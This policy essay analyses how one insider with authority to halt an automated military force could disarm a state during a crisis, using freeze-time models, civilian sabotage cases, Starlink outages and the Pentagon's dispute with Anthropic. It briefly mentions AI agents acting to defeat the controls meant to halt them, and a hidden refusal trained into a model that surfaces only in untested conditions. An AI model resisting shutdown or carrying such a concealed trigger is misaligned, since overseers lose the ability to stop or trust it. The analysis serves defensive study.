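# A Single Insider Using Halt Authority to Disarm a State During a Crisis

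## Halt authority and the danger of one person misusing it

An armed force that relies on automated weapons needs some way of stopping them, and the power to do so may rest with a single official. If that official works for an enemy or acts under threat, the same power can disarm the state. In a hypothetical case, a coastal state guards a strait with drones, crewless boats and missile batteries that find and engage targets by themselves. An invasion fleet sits loaded across the water when the officer with halt authority orders the defending force to stop. The order is genuine and the codes are correct, so the drones fly home. The fleet sails, and the officer's colleagues spend the next two hours looking for a nonexistent malfunction because they assume one prompted the halt.

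### Terms

An *automated force* consists of the weapons and support systems that carry out missions largely without a human decision at each step. Support systems are included because a drone that depends on a relay aircraft or a targeting server can do little once that system stops. *Halt authority* is the recognised power to order all or part of an automated force to stop. A person who has that power is a *holder*, and the message a holder sends to use it is a *halt order*. A halted machine goes into its *safe state*, which, depending on the design, means holding fire, returning to base, landing or powering down. An *override* is a decision by other authorised people to cancel a halt. Orders for human troops to stop are called *stand-down orders*, a separate term because soldiers can question an order or delay carrying it out.

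An *insider* is a holder or other trusted person who uses legitimate access for an enemy or a private cause, as the officer at the strait does. A hacker who stole the officer's codes and sent the same message would be committing *impersonation*, which calls for different defences. Better authentication makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't stop the officer, who passes every check.

Halts can go wrong in two ways. A *false halt* is one that nobody should have ordered, whether through treachery, coercion or error. A *missed halt* is one that the situation called for but that nobody ordered, or that did not take effect. Treachery and error both count as causes of false halts because a missile battery is frozen either way, but treachery is more dangerous because of its timing.

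### Why stopping is easier than launching

Most dangerous machinery is easier to stop than to start. Any worker on a factory floor may hit the emergency stop, while restarting the line usually takes a supervisor and several checks. The same reasoning applies to weapons, with more at stake. Nobody can recall a missile that has hit an airliner, and a strike on the wrong country's ship may start a war. Operators can switch a halted drone back on, so a needless halt seems to waste some time at worst. If a mistaken launch is permanent and a mistaken halt is only temporary, it makes sense to require many signatures and much evidence before a launch and very little before a halt.

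The main American policy on these weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), leans the same way. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. But trained operators must be able to deactivate a system's functions through clear procedures. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for further input. The comparison is loose, because approval to field a weapon is not permission to fire it, but each rule favours not shooting when there is doubt.

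All of this assumes that little happens while the force is stopped. That is true on a factory floor, but in a military crisis a rival may be waiting for the force to stop. The harm then depends on whether two periods overlap. The *freeze time* runs from the moment the halt order takes effect until the force can fight again. The *decisive window* is the period in which an attacker gains most from the defender's inaction. If the two do not overlap, a false halt causes some loss of readiness and some embarrassment. If they do, the force can still be restarted, but the attacker may already have landed troops, and the defender could reverse that only by fighting a harder battle, if at all.

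An insider can also choose when to halt the force, which makes a deliberate freeze far more likely than an accidental one to come when the enemy can exploit it. Suppose a force suffers one accidental freeze a year, lasting an hour and starting at a random time, and the enemy's best chance comes in one particular six-hour window. The freeze overlaps the window if it begins at any time from an hour before the window opens until the window closes. That is 7 hours out of 8,760, or about 0.08%. An insider who knows the enemy's timetable can bring the figure close to 100%. These numbers are invented, and they somewhat understate the risk from accidents, because honest mistakes probably cluster in crises too, when operators are tired and the machines meet untested conditions. But even if a crisis made accidental freezes a hundred times more likely, the chance would only reach about 8%.

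The usual argument for making weapons easy to halt is sound for random faults but weak against an enemy who can arrange a halt. Easy halts can still be justified, since a halt may be the only way to stop a faulty weapon from harming civilians. But giving one person sole control over the halt needs its own justification, as would requiring several people to agree before a shutdown.

### What current rules require

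Public rules on autonomous weapons mostly come from a fear that a weapon won't be stopped when it should be. They require that people be able to stop it, but contain very little about who those people are or what happens if one of them is disloyal.

Directive 3000.09 is the most developed of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, it does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive binds the use of AI in weapons to a set of ethical principles, one of which requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It also defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These provisions apply to individual systems. The directive does not name anyone who may halt a whole force or set out any check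 on such a person.

The directive's security provisions come closer to the problem but don't cover it. Designers must guard against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which covers impersonators but not insiders, who are authorised. The list of possible causes of failure includes human error, jamming, spoofing and infiltration of the supply chain, but a bribed official would fit only under the catch-all for other enemy actions. One clause suggests some awareness of the opposite danger, that weapons will fail to act when needed. It specifies that minimising failure does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". But this is a standard for weapon design and doesn't apply to an order that freezes a working weapon. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover much of the support on which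 an automated force depends.

Commanders can already order subordinates to cease fire, and armed forces vet people for sensitive posts. These rules fill part of the gap, but they developed around human troops and do not settle who should be able to halt a networked force with one message.

The 2023 wording may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new text has replaced the old one. Halt authority has not been prominent in the debate over the update. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, for instance of how narrowly an operator must specify a group of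 targets. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system to include the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets. Under that definition, the duty to make sure weapons can be deactivated would also apply to the software, and switching off one shared piece of it could stop every weapon that depends on it.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill in June 2026 that would put a similar duty into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require human operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended or illegal behaviour. The reference to illegal behaviour goes beyond the directive's wording. The bill does not specify who may order a halt or who checks that person.

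The bill also exempts from its duties supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks that try to overwhelm a defence by numbers). This matters for the strait example because a defender would need these weapons first in a surprise attack. Their operators could still halt them, since the bill's definition of a supervised weapon includes an operator override, but the bill's rules on testing and oversight would not apply to that override. The directive excuses a similar but narrower group of defensive weapons from senior review and leaves its other requirements in place.

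Much of the Coons-Reed text went into the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require methods for "intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It would also require the military to keep records of how systems select their targets, and to set up a repository of failures and near misses. The association's account doesn't mention any duty to record who halted a system and why, which an investigator would want to know after a suspicious halt.

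International talks have produced less. A group of governmental experts met for three years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's December working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have states ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms to destroy or deactivate themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could comply with a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour and that no official can stop sooner. The draft calls for a responsible chain of command but does not specify who in that chain may order a halt.

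That draft preceded the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the result as "significantly watered down". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. The December wording on deactivation is therefore evidence of what the negotiators were discussing, not of what states accepted. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate endorsed human control over these weapons but wanted each state to decide its form and methods. A government with that view is unlikely to accept an international rule on who holds halt authority.

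The review conference ended on 21 November. The participating states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiating such rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any one state could block the negotiations. The outcome leaves both the power to halt and the checks on it to national governments.

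### How far automation has gone

Weapons that pick their own targets have killed people, but no state yet appears to depend on them for its defence. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, November 2026) describes two attacks in Ukraine. In the first, about two years before the essay, a swarm of ten drones descended on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants; a Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. In the second, in July 2026, an experimental Russian drone flew at propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to a human operator, so no halt order could have reached it in flight. Just Security also describes the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025 that can reportedly find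 and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. Activists cited by ABC News say that such weapons have been used only in select instances and have not been widely rolled out. On Just Security's reading of the directive, the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons.

How much one person could stop at once depends on who holds halt authority. If it rests with the operators of each system, a disloyal operator can stop a battery or a flight of drones, but the rest of the force fights on. The strait example requires more centralised control, and some elements of that are appearing. Just Security reports that the arms company Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator", although in practice its operators have reportedly approved each attack. In the autumn of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous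 Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance that followed two months later. Such a command need not give one officer the power to halt everything under it, but neither the directive nor the Coons-Reed bill would prevent that.

The attacks in Ukraine show what happens when machines strike without a final human decision, but they did not involve an official disarming a state by halting its automated force. Such forces are still small and scattered, so an insider has had little to disarm in this way. The officer at the strait is a projection from present trends, so evidence on how such a person might act, and how much damage might follow, has to come from human armies and from other systems that one trusted person can shut down.

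## What happens when a halt order is sent

A halt order goes through seven steps. A holder of halt authority issues it, the network authenticates and broadcasts it, and the machines receive it and enter their safe state. Later someone releases the halt, and crews restart the force. Armed forces do not publish how their systems handle such an order, so this sequence is reconstructed from common engineering practice. The examples from the strait are invented.

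### From the holder to the machines

The officer at the strait chooses which units the order will stop, which safe state they should enter and what reason to give. An honest officer would stop only the units the fault requires, but an insider would stop as many as the system allows and give a believable reason, such as a report that the drones have mistaken fishing boats for landing craft.

How easily the officer gets away with this depends on what evidence the rules require. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that stopping a dangerous system depends on institutions as much as on switches, and that rules must settle who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. If a halt order worked the same way, the officer would not need to forge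 any evidence.

The network then checks where the order came from. In a typical scheme, the holder carries a token that contains a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the order. Each machine has a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If anyone alters the message, the check fails. A counter or time stamp in the message stops an enemy from replaying a recording of a genuine order.

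A valid signature proves that the order came from the holder's token and arrived unaltered. If the token also requires a PIN or a fingerprint, the signature is good evidence that the holder was there, but it doesn't show why they sent the order. The signature is equally valid whether the holder found a real fault, took a bribe or had family held hostage. A duress code, a second PIN that seems to work normally but raises an alarm, could help a holder whose family is being held hostage, but a bribed holder would just enter the usual PIN. Strong authentication may even make an insider's work easier, since colleagues who know that nobody can forge an order have less reason to question one.

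Satellites, relay aircraft and ground radios then carry the order to the whole force, perhaps within seconds. That speed helps when a weapon is malfunctioning, but it leaves nobody time to intercept a treacherous order. If the officer halts a shared targeting server instead of the boats that depend on it, the staff ashore see only a loss of data that looks like a technical fault. Perez describes a similar dependence in rail networks, where stopping one train affects others, so a safe stop has to be coordinated.

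Each machine that receives the order verifies it and sends an acknowledgement. Some machines will be out of range or jammed, so part of the force may keep fighting. If the acknowledgements go only to the console of the officer who holds halt authority, that officer knows better than anyone else which batteries are still active. A disloyal officer could give the enemy a list of them and falsely tell colleagues that the halt covered only one flight of drones.

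### What a halted machine does

The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI to a halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. For weapons, four safe states are plausible, and they differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse.

A machine that holds fire with its sensors on keeps moving and tracking targets, so a single release message can return it to the fight. A drone sent back to base has to fly out again, and if it has landed it may need fuel and a free runway first. A drone that lands at the nearest clear spot may come down where its owners can't reach it. Powering down is usually the hardest to reverse. The machine loses its picture of the battlefield, and a crew may have to start it by hand, run its self-tests, reload its cryptographic keys and wait for it to find its targets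 again. Restart times vary widely between systems.

The order in which machines stop matters too. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in stages. A crewless boat that stops in a shipping lane is a hazard, and so is an air defence battery that powers down while missiles are in flight.

An order to hold fire is a weak remedy if the software itself is at fault, because the faulty software has to carry it out. Powering down is safer against a malfunction, but it also lets an insider keep the system out of action the longest. The insider could claim that an enemy has tampered with the software, which would justify both powering down and the slowest checks before a restart.

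### Release and restart

Release is the decision to lift the halt, and restart is the physical work that follows. If only the person who ordered a halt can lift it, an insider can prolong it just by being unreachable. If other officials can override it, they first have to realise that the halt was false. A rule that nobody may restart a weapon until engineers have found the fault is sensible after a real malfunction, but after a false halt it only lengthens the freeze time, because there is no fault to find.

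Existing law offers little guidance on what happens after a halt order is sent. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

He also describes a recent civilian stop that went further than the order required. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the security bypass that prompted the order. The comparison is loose, because this was a dispute over a commercial service and involved no treachery. But a halt order for "all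 units that might share the fault" could widen in the same way if nobody knew which units those were.

### When the link is lost

A designer also has to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its commanders. If it continues, jamming can't disarm it, but a halt order sent in good faith can't stop it either. The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack could not be recalled for this reason. If it stops, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can halt it without recruiting an insider.

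Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a weapon pause before any irreversible action and abort unless authorisation arrives within a set time. Low-risk actions, such as moving or collecting sensor data, could go ahead without approval. He worries that a machine can finish an attack before its human supervisor has had time to object, and his design would prevent that. In the strait, however, the insider would no longer need to send a halt order. An officer who controlled the authorisations could freeze the force by withholding them, which would be easier to explain away than a signed order.

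A compromise is to let the weapon continue its last approved mission for a limited time and then stop. This protects it against brief jamming, but makes the time limit valuable information for an attacker. If an insider reveals that the boats stop after 40 minutes without contact, the attacker knows how long to jam them before sailing.

Jamming can also prolong a halt that an insider has already ordered, because drones that are holding fire need a message to release them. If the enemy starts jamming just after the halt order goes through, the insider's superiors may discover the treachery within minutes and still be unable to reach the drones. Even the mildest safe state can then last through the decisive period.

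### The people who are no longer there

A general's stand-down order to human troops may pass through a corps, a brigade and a battalion before it reaches the crew of a missile battery, and anyone along the way can ask for confirmation, delay or refuse. A battery commander who sees an invasion fleet on radar has good reason to call headquarters before switching off the launchers. Even a short delay gives an honest superior a chance to countermand the order.

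If a halt order passes through five officers, each might have a 20% chance of questioning one that makes no sense. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one questions it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If each also has a 5% chance of questioning a proper order, the chain delays about 23% of proper halts. These figures are invented, and assuming independence overstates how well a human chain catches bad orders, because each officer may assume that the one above has already checked. The chain's value depends on how much more likely its members are to question a bad order than a proper one.

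Human troops also tend to stop unevenly. If one battery commander in five refuses the order, a fifth of the batteries keep firing, which may be enough to slow a landing. Machines running the same software all accept a valid order, so every one that receives it stops. An automated force therefore loses this partial defence against treachery, along with the local knowledge of people who can see what the enemy is doing.

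A state gains speed and certainty when its halt orders go directly to machines instead of through a chain of officers. A missile heading for a ferry may hit it before five officers have finished their telephone calls. Troops who are angry or frightened may ignore a proper stand-down order, and some may never hear of it. A machine has no such reasons to keep firing, although engineers can no longer take its obedience for granted. Perez observes that the law has always treated people as capable of resisting a stop and machines as inert, and that capable AI agents break this distinction because they can act to defeat the controls meant to halt them. Insofar as weapons do obey, an official with halt authority, whether honest or dishonest, can stop them far more reliably than a human army.

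### Two abuses of civilian safety functions

Two civilian cases show how people have misused machinery's safety functions. Neither involved weapons, and the cases differ in who had access.

On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in northern Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The valve was meant for emptying the oil quickly into a reserve tank during a fire, but there was no fire and nobody had ordered it opened. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) at first credited the staff with shutting down the plant, but was later corrected because the shutdown had been automatic.

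The turbine suffered major damage despite the automatic shutdown. VRT NWS put the repairs at €30 million, and Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the operator, Electrabel, could lose €40 million a month in income during the outage. Electrabel eventually set the restart for 21 December, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The sabotage took effect in 37 minutes and put the reactor out of service for about four and a half months.

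The sabotage at Doel 4 was almost certainly the work of an insider, though nobody has proved who did it. Belgium's nuclear regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention", Nuclear Engineering International reported. A company spokesman told Power Engineering that no outsiders had entered the plant, but he declined to say whether an employee could have done it. Investigators looked into terrorism, and the inquiry ended inconclusively after seven years. The motive is therefore unknown, and the case is better evidence about access than about loyalty. The saboteur needed only access to a fire drain, which has to work quickly and without much permission.

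Trains in Poland stop when their radios receive a particular sequence of tones called the radio-stop signal. On Friday 25 August 2023, someone impersonating an authorised sender transmitted it near the north-western city of Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More stoppages followed elsewhere over the weekend.

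Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in the eastern city of Białystok on the Sunday. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reported that they were accused of sending the signal three times that morning, so the charge did not cover the Szczecin stoppages. An official said another incident took place after their arrest, according to TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023). One suspect was a police officer. His department's work included covert surveillance of transport, according to Polskie Radio, but he had no authority over the trains.

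The stop signal sent to Polish trains worked because their radios couldn't verify who was sending it. In Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik explained that the system uses no encryption, so a tone generator and a suitable radio are enough to send the signal. The motive remains unclear. Polish railways carry most Western military aid to Ukraine, and people reportedly heard the Russian anthem during some of the stoppages, but a cybersecurity website quoted by Notes from Poland said the incidents were probably a prank.

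Authentication would have blocked the false stop signals sent to Polish trains, at the risk of rejecting a genuine warning from someone with the wrong equipment. It would have made little difference at the Doel nuclear plant, where the saboteur was apparently authorized to be in the building. The consequences also differed because of what each machine did when it stopped. The trains were undamaged and moved again within about two and a half hours. The turbine at Doel needed months of repair, even though the reactor shut down correctly. For an automated force, a halt that leaves weapons intact would limit what an insider could achieve, but only if the state they enter when halted can't itself damage them.

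### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People outside the armed forces may also be able to disable a weapon, because suppliers write and maintain much of the software. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain partly because it feared the company might disable a weapon. The government did not identify any occasion when Anthropic had shut down a military operation.

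Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. In early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The company attributed the episode to a misunderstanding and told the department it had no objection to that use.

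In its April appeal brief, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that it cannot see what a model is doing or switch it off once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon can test each model beforehand. The company defends the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough to control them.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the technical part of this argument on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A deployed Claude does not change by itself. To update it, the company must supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The restrictions on warfare and surveillance were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.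 By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a backdoor. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that it broke the procurement law it relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also referred to the danger of "overly constrained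 AI models shutting down unexpectedly". They held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition of a supply chain risk depends only on what a company does. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that she thought Congress was targeting deliberate and deceptive subversion.

The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings can stand together. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that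 the court would probably grant it.

The effect of a halt order depends mainly on whether the supplier runs a live service or hands over a finished product. A company running a satellite network such as Starlink can cut off a force in the middle of a battle. On the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not do that to a deployed Claude. It could decline to supply the next version, which would hurt the military over months. A requirement to ask the supplier's permission would be more dangerous in a crisis. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. If a military operation depended on such a call, a supplier could stop it by refusing or by not answering.

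The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that the government itself keep the power to stop mission-critical AI, freeze an approved version and restore an earlier one. These powers would protect a force against a supplier's later changes, but not against a refusal that a disloyal engineer had trained into the approved version to appear only in circumstances the tests never covered. Nothing in the California record suggests that anyone at Anthropic did this. A weapon that stopped because of such a refusal would have received no halt order, so there would be no signature to trace and no order to override.

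## What a short freeze can cost

However an automated force comes to be halted, its freeze time is the sum of four delays:

*freeze time = noticing + verifying + releasing + restarting*

Noticing ends when someone other than the insider, with the authority to act, learns that a halt order has stopped the force. Verifying means finding out whether the order was justified, for instance by calling the holder, examining the supposed fault and checking what the enemy is doing. Releasing includes the time the release message takes to reach the machines, and restarting lasts until the weapons can fight. At the strait, the officer's colleagues noticed the halt almost at once and spent their two hours verifying the order.

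How much a freeze matters depends on the kind of attack. A fleet sailing at 15 knots covers 12.5 nautical miles in 50 minutes, so it could not cross a wide strait during a freeze of that length. But drones and missiles could destroy the batteries that would have sunk the fleet in that time. A freeze much shorter than the invasion can therefore decide its outcome.

### An invented raid

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the four delays lead to damage. Suppose an enemy sends 300 drones and missiles, which arrive at a steady five a minute for an hour. A working defence stops 80% of them, so one a minute gets through, or 60 in all.

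Suppose an insider's halt takes effect just as the first weapon arrives. The defenders need 10 minutes to notice, 15 to verify, 5 to release and 20 to restart, so the freeze lasts 50 minutes. During it, 250 weapons arrive unopposed. The restarted defence stops 40 of the last 50, so 260 get through in total, more than four times as many as without the halt.

Each minute of the freeze lets through five weapons instead of one. In general, if *N* weapons arrive evenly over *T* minutes, a working defence stops a share *p* of them, and the freeze covers *F* minutes of the raid, the number that get through is *N*(1 − *p*) + *NpF*/*T*. Here that is 60 + 4*F*. Halving the freeze to 25 minutes reduces the total to 160.

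A minute saved is worth the same four weapons whichever delay it comes from, so the defenders should start with the delay that is easiest to shorten, usually the time it takes to notice the halt. An automatic alert to a second headquarters whenever a halt takes effect requires little more than a data link and a duty officer to watch it. It also leaves an honest holder of halt authority just as free to stop the force. The alert may arrive in seconds, but somebody still has to read and understand it, so suppose it cuts the time to notice from ten minutes to five.

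Restarting is the longest delay, and weapons that start faster would be expensive. But crews can warm up the weapons with the firing controls locked while others verify the order. The 20 minutes of restarting then overlap with the 20 minutes of verifying and releasing, so restarting adds no further delay. This takes practice and a reliable lock, and it would be unwise if the reported fault made the weapon dangerous as soon as it had power.

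| Invented case | Noticing | Verifying | Releasing | Restarting after release | Freeze time (minutes) | Weapons that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | – | – | – | – | 0 | 60 |
| Halt, no precautions | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 260 |
| Automatic alert | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 240 |
| Warm-up while verifying | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 180 |
| Alert and warm-up | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 160 |

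The alert is the cheapest measure but saves only 20 weapons, while the warm-up saves 80. Neither speeds up verification. That delay is the riskiest to shorten, because some halts are justified and a hurried check could put a faulty weapon back into action. Releasing takes only five minutes here. Halts that expire unless renewed could shorten it further, but jamming could make it the longest delay.

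The model probably understates the damage from a 25-minute freeze. An attacker that knows the defence will be down for 25 minutes will try to fit the whole raid into that time, and if it succeeds, all 300 weapons get through. That depends on how many launchers it has and how well it can time slow drones and fast missiles to arrive together. The model also assumes that the defence comes back undamaged. If the first weapons hit the defence's radars and launchers, and it can then stop only half of what follows, about 213 weapons get through.

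A freeze also removes most of the benefit of a better defence. Raising the share of weapons stopped from 80% to 95% would stop 45 more weapons in a raid with no halt. With a 50-minute freeze, it would stop seven or eight more, because the improved defence would operate for only ten minutes. A state that spends heavily on interceptors and little on recovering from a false halt may get much less protection than it paid for.

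The size of the invented raid is realistic. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a quarterly report to the U.S. Congress, says Russia launched about 19,044 drones and missiles at Ukraine from January to March 2026, or roughly 210 a day. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, an analysis from a Polish think tank, cites Ukrainian air force figures of 408 drones and 37 cruise missiles for a single large raid on 7 February. The defenders reportedly destroyed 382 of the drones and 24 of the missiles.

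If a false halt had covered that whole raid, as many as 408 drones might have got through instead of 26. The next evening Russia reportedly fired 11 Iskander-M ballistic missiles at Kyiv and nearby Vasylkiv, and the defenders stopped only one, so a freeze would have made almost no difference. An insider's halt helps an enemy most when the defence would otherwise have stopped its weapons.

### Starlink near Kherson in 2022

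The closest measurements of such a freeze come from a comparable system, Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Both armies in Ukraine have used it to fly drones, direct artillery and pass orders, and each has lost access to it at a bad moment.

In July 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that in late September 2022 Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut coverage over areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. The report drew on three people familiar with the order, according to ARISE News' *Reuters*, which summarises the investigation. SpaceX staff complied, and at least 100 terminals went offline. Ukrainian drones lost their connection and artillery units could no longer coordinate their fire. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson city, "stalled entirely".

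SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong. Musk had already denied disabling the terminals. Zadorozhnyy, in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, quotes an earlier post in which Musk promised that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals". Reuters' sources said Musk feared that a successful Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear response. Mishchenko (2025), in *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022*, writes that a former White House official told Reuters some American officials shared that fear. If the report is right, Musk stopped part of another country's operation for a reason that he and some officials thought good, and he was not working for that country's enemy.

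The evidence that terminals lost their connection is stronger than the evidence about what followed. Encirclements fail for many reasons, and the claim that the outage caused this one to fail comes from people on the side that lost the connection. Ukraine still retook Beryslav, along with Kherson city, in the campaign that ended in November. At most, the outage delayed Ukraine and deprived it of the chance to trap the Russian troops there. That chance may have lasted only days, so even a temporary loss of communications could matter.

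### The block on Russian terminals in 2026

Russian forces had been getting Starlink terminals through third countries since at least 2024, and by the end of 2025 they were fitting them to drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres. With a Starlink terminal, it could hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and jamming had little effect on it.

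Ukraine and SpaceX closed off this access in stages. By 31 January 2026 the service no longer worked on terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to *No connection*, a report by the Russian independent news outlet The Insider. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced a whitelist of registered terminals, and according to OSW all others were cut off on 5 February. Most Ukrainian users had registered in time and kept their connection.

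The block hurt some Russian operations more than others. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve cites American military and intelligence assessments that Russian capabilities were "temporarily yet significantly degraded". The Insider found that Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly posted videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, posted none in the first weeks of February. Some soldiers at the front went back to radios and field telephones.

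The number of Russian attacks is ambiguous evidence, because much of the apparent drop was a return to normal after one unusually violent day. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and never more than 200 a day in the following week, but the average for January and February was about 180 a day.

How long the disruption lasted also depended on the task. By 9 February, four days after the cut-off, Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own satellites, and its drone units were making more use of mesh networks, in which drones and relays pass signals to one another. Soldiers complained that the replacement dishes were bulky, lost their signal in wind and snow, and gave away their positions. By Ukrainian estimates, rebuilding the Russian chains of command would take up to six months. An automated force might recover just as unevenly after a halt, with some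 batteries firing again long before the network that coordinates them was working properly.

The hurry to reconnect also left Russian soldiers open to deception. A Ukrainian hacker group set up fake registration services on the messaging app Telegram, and soldiers who wanted their terminals back sent it the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation. After a false halt, an enemy could likewise send fake release instructions to crews desperate to restart.

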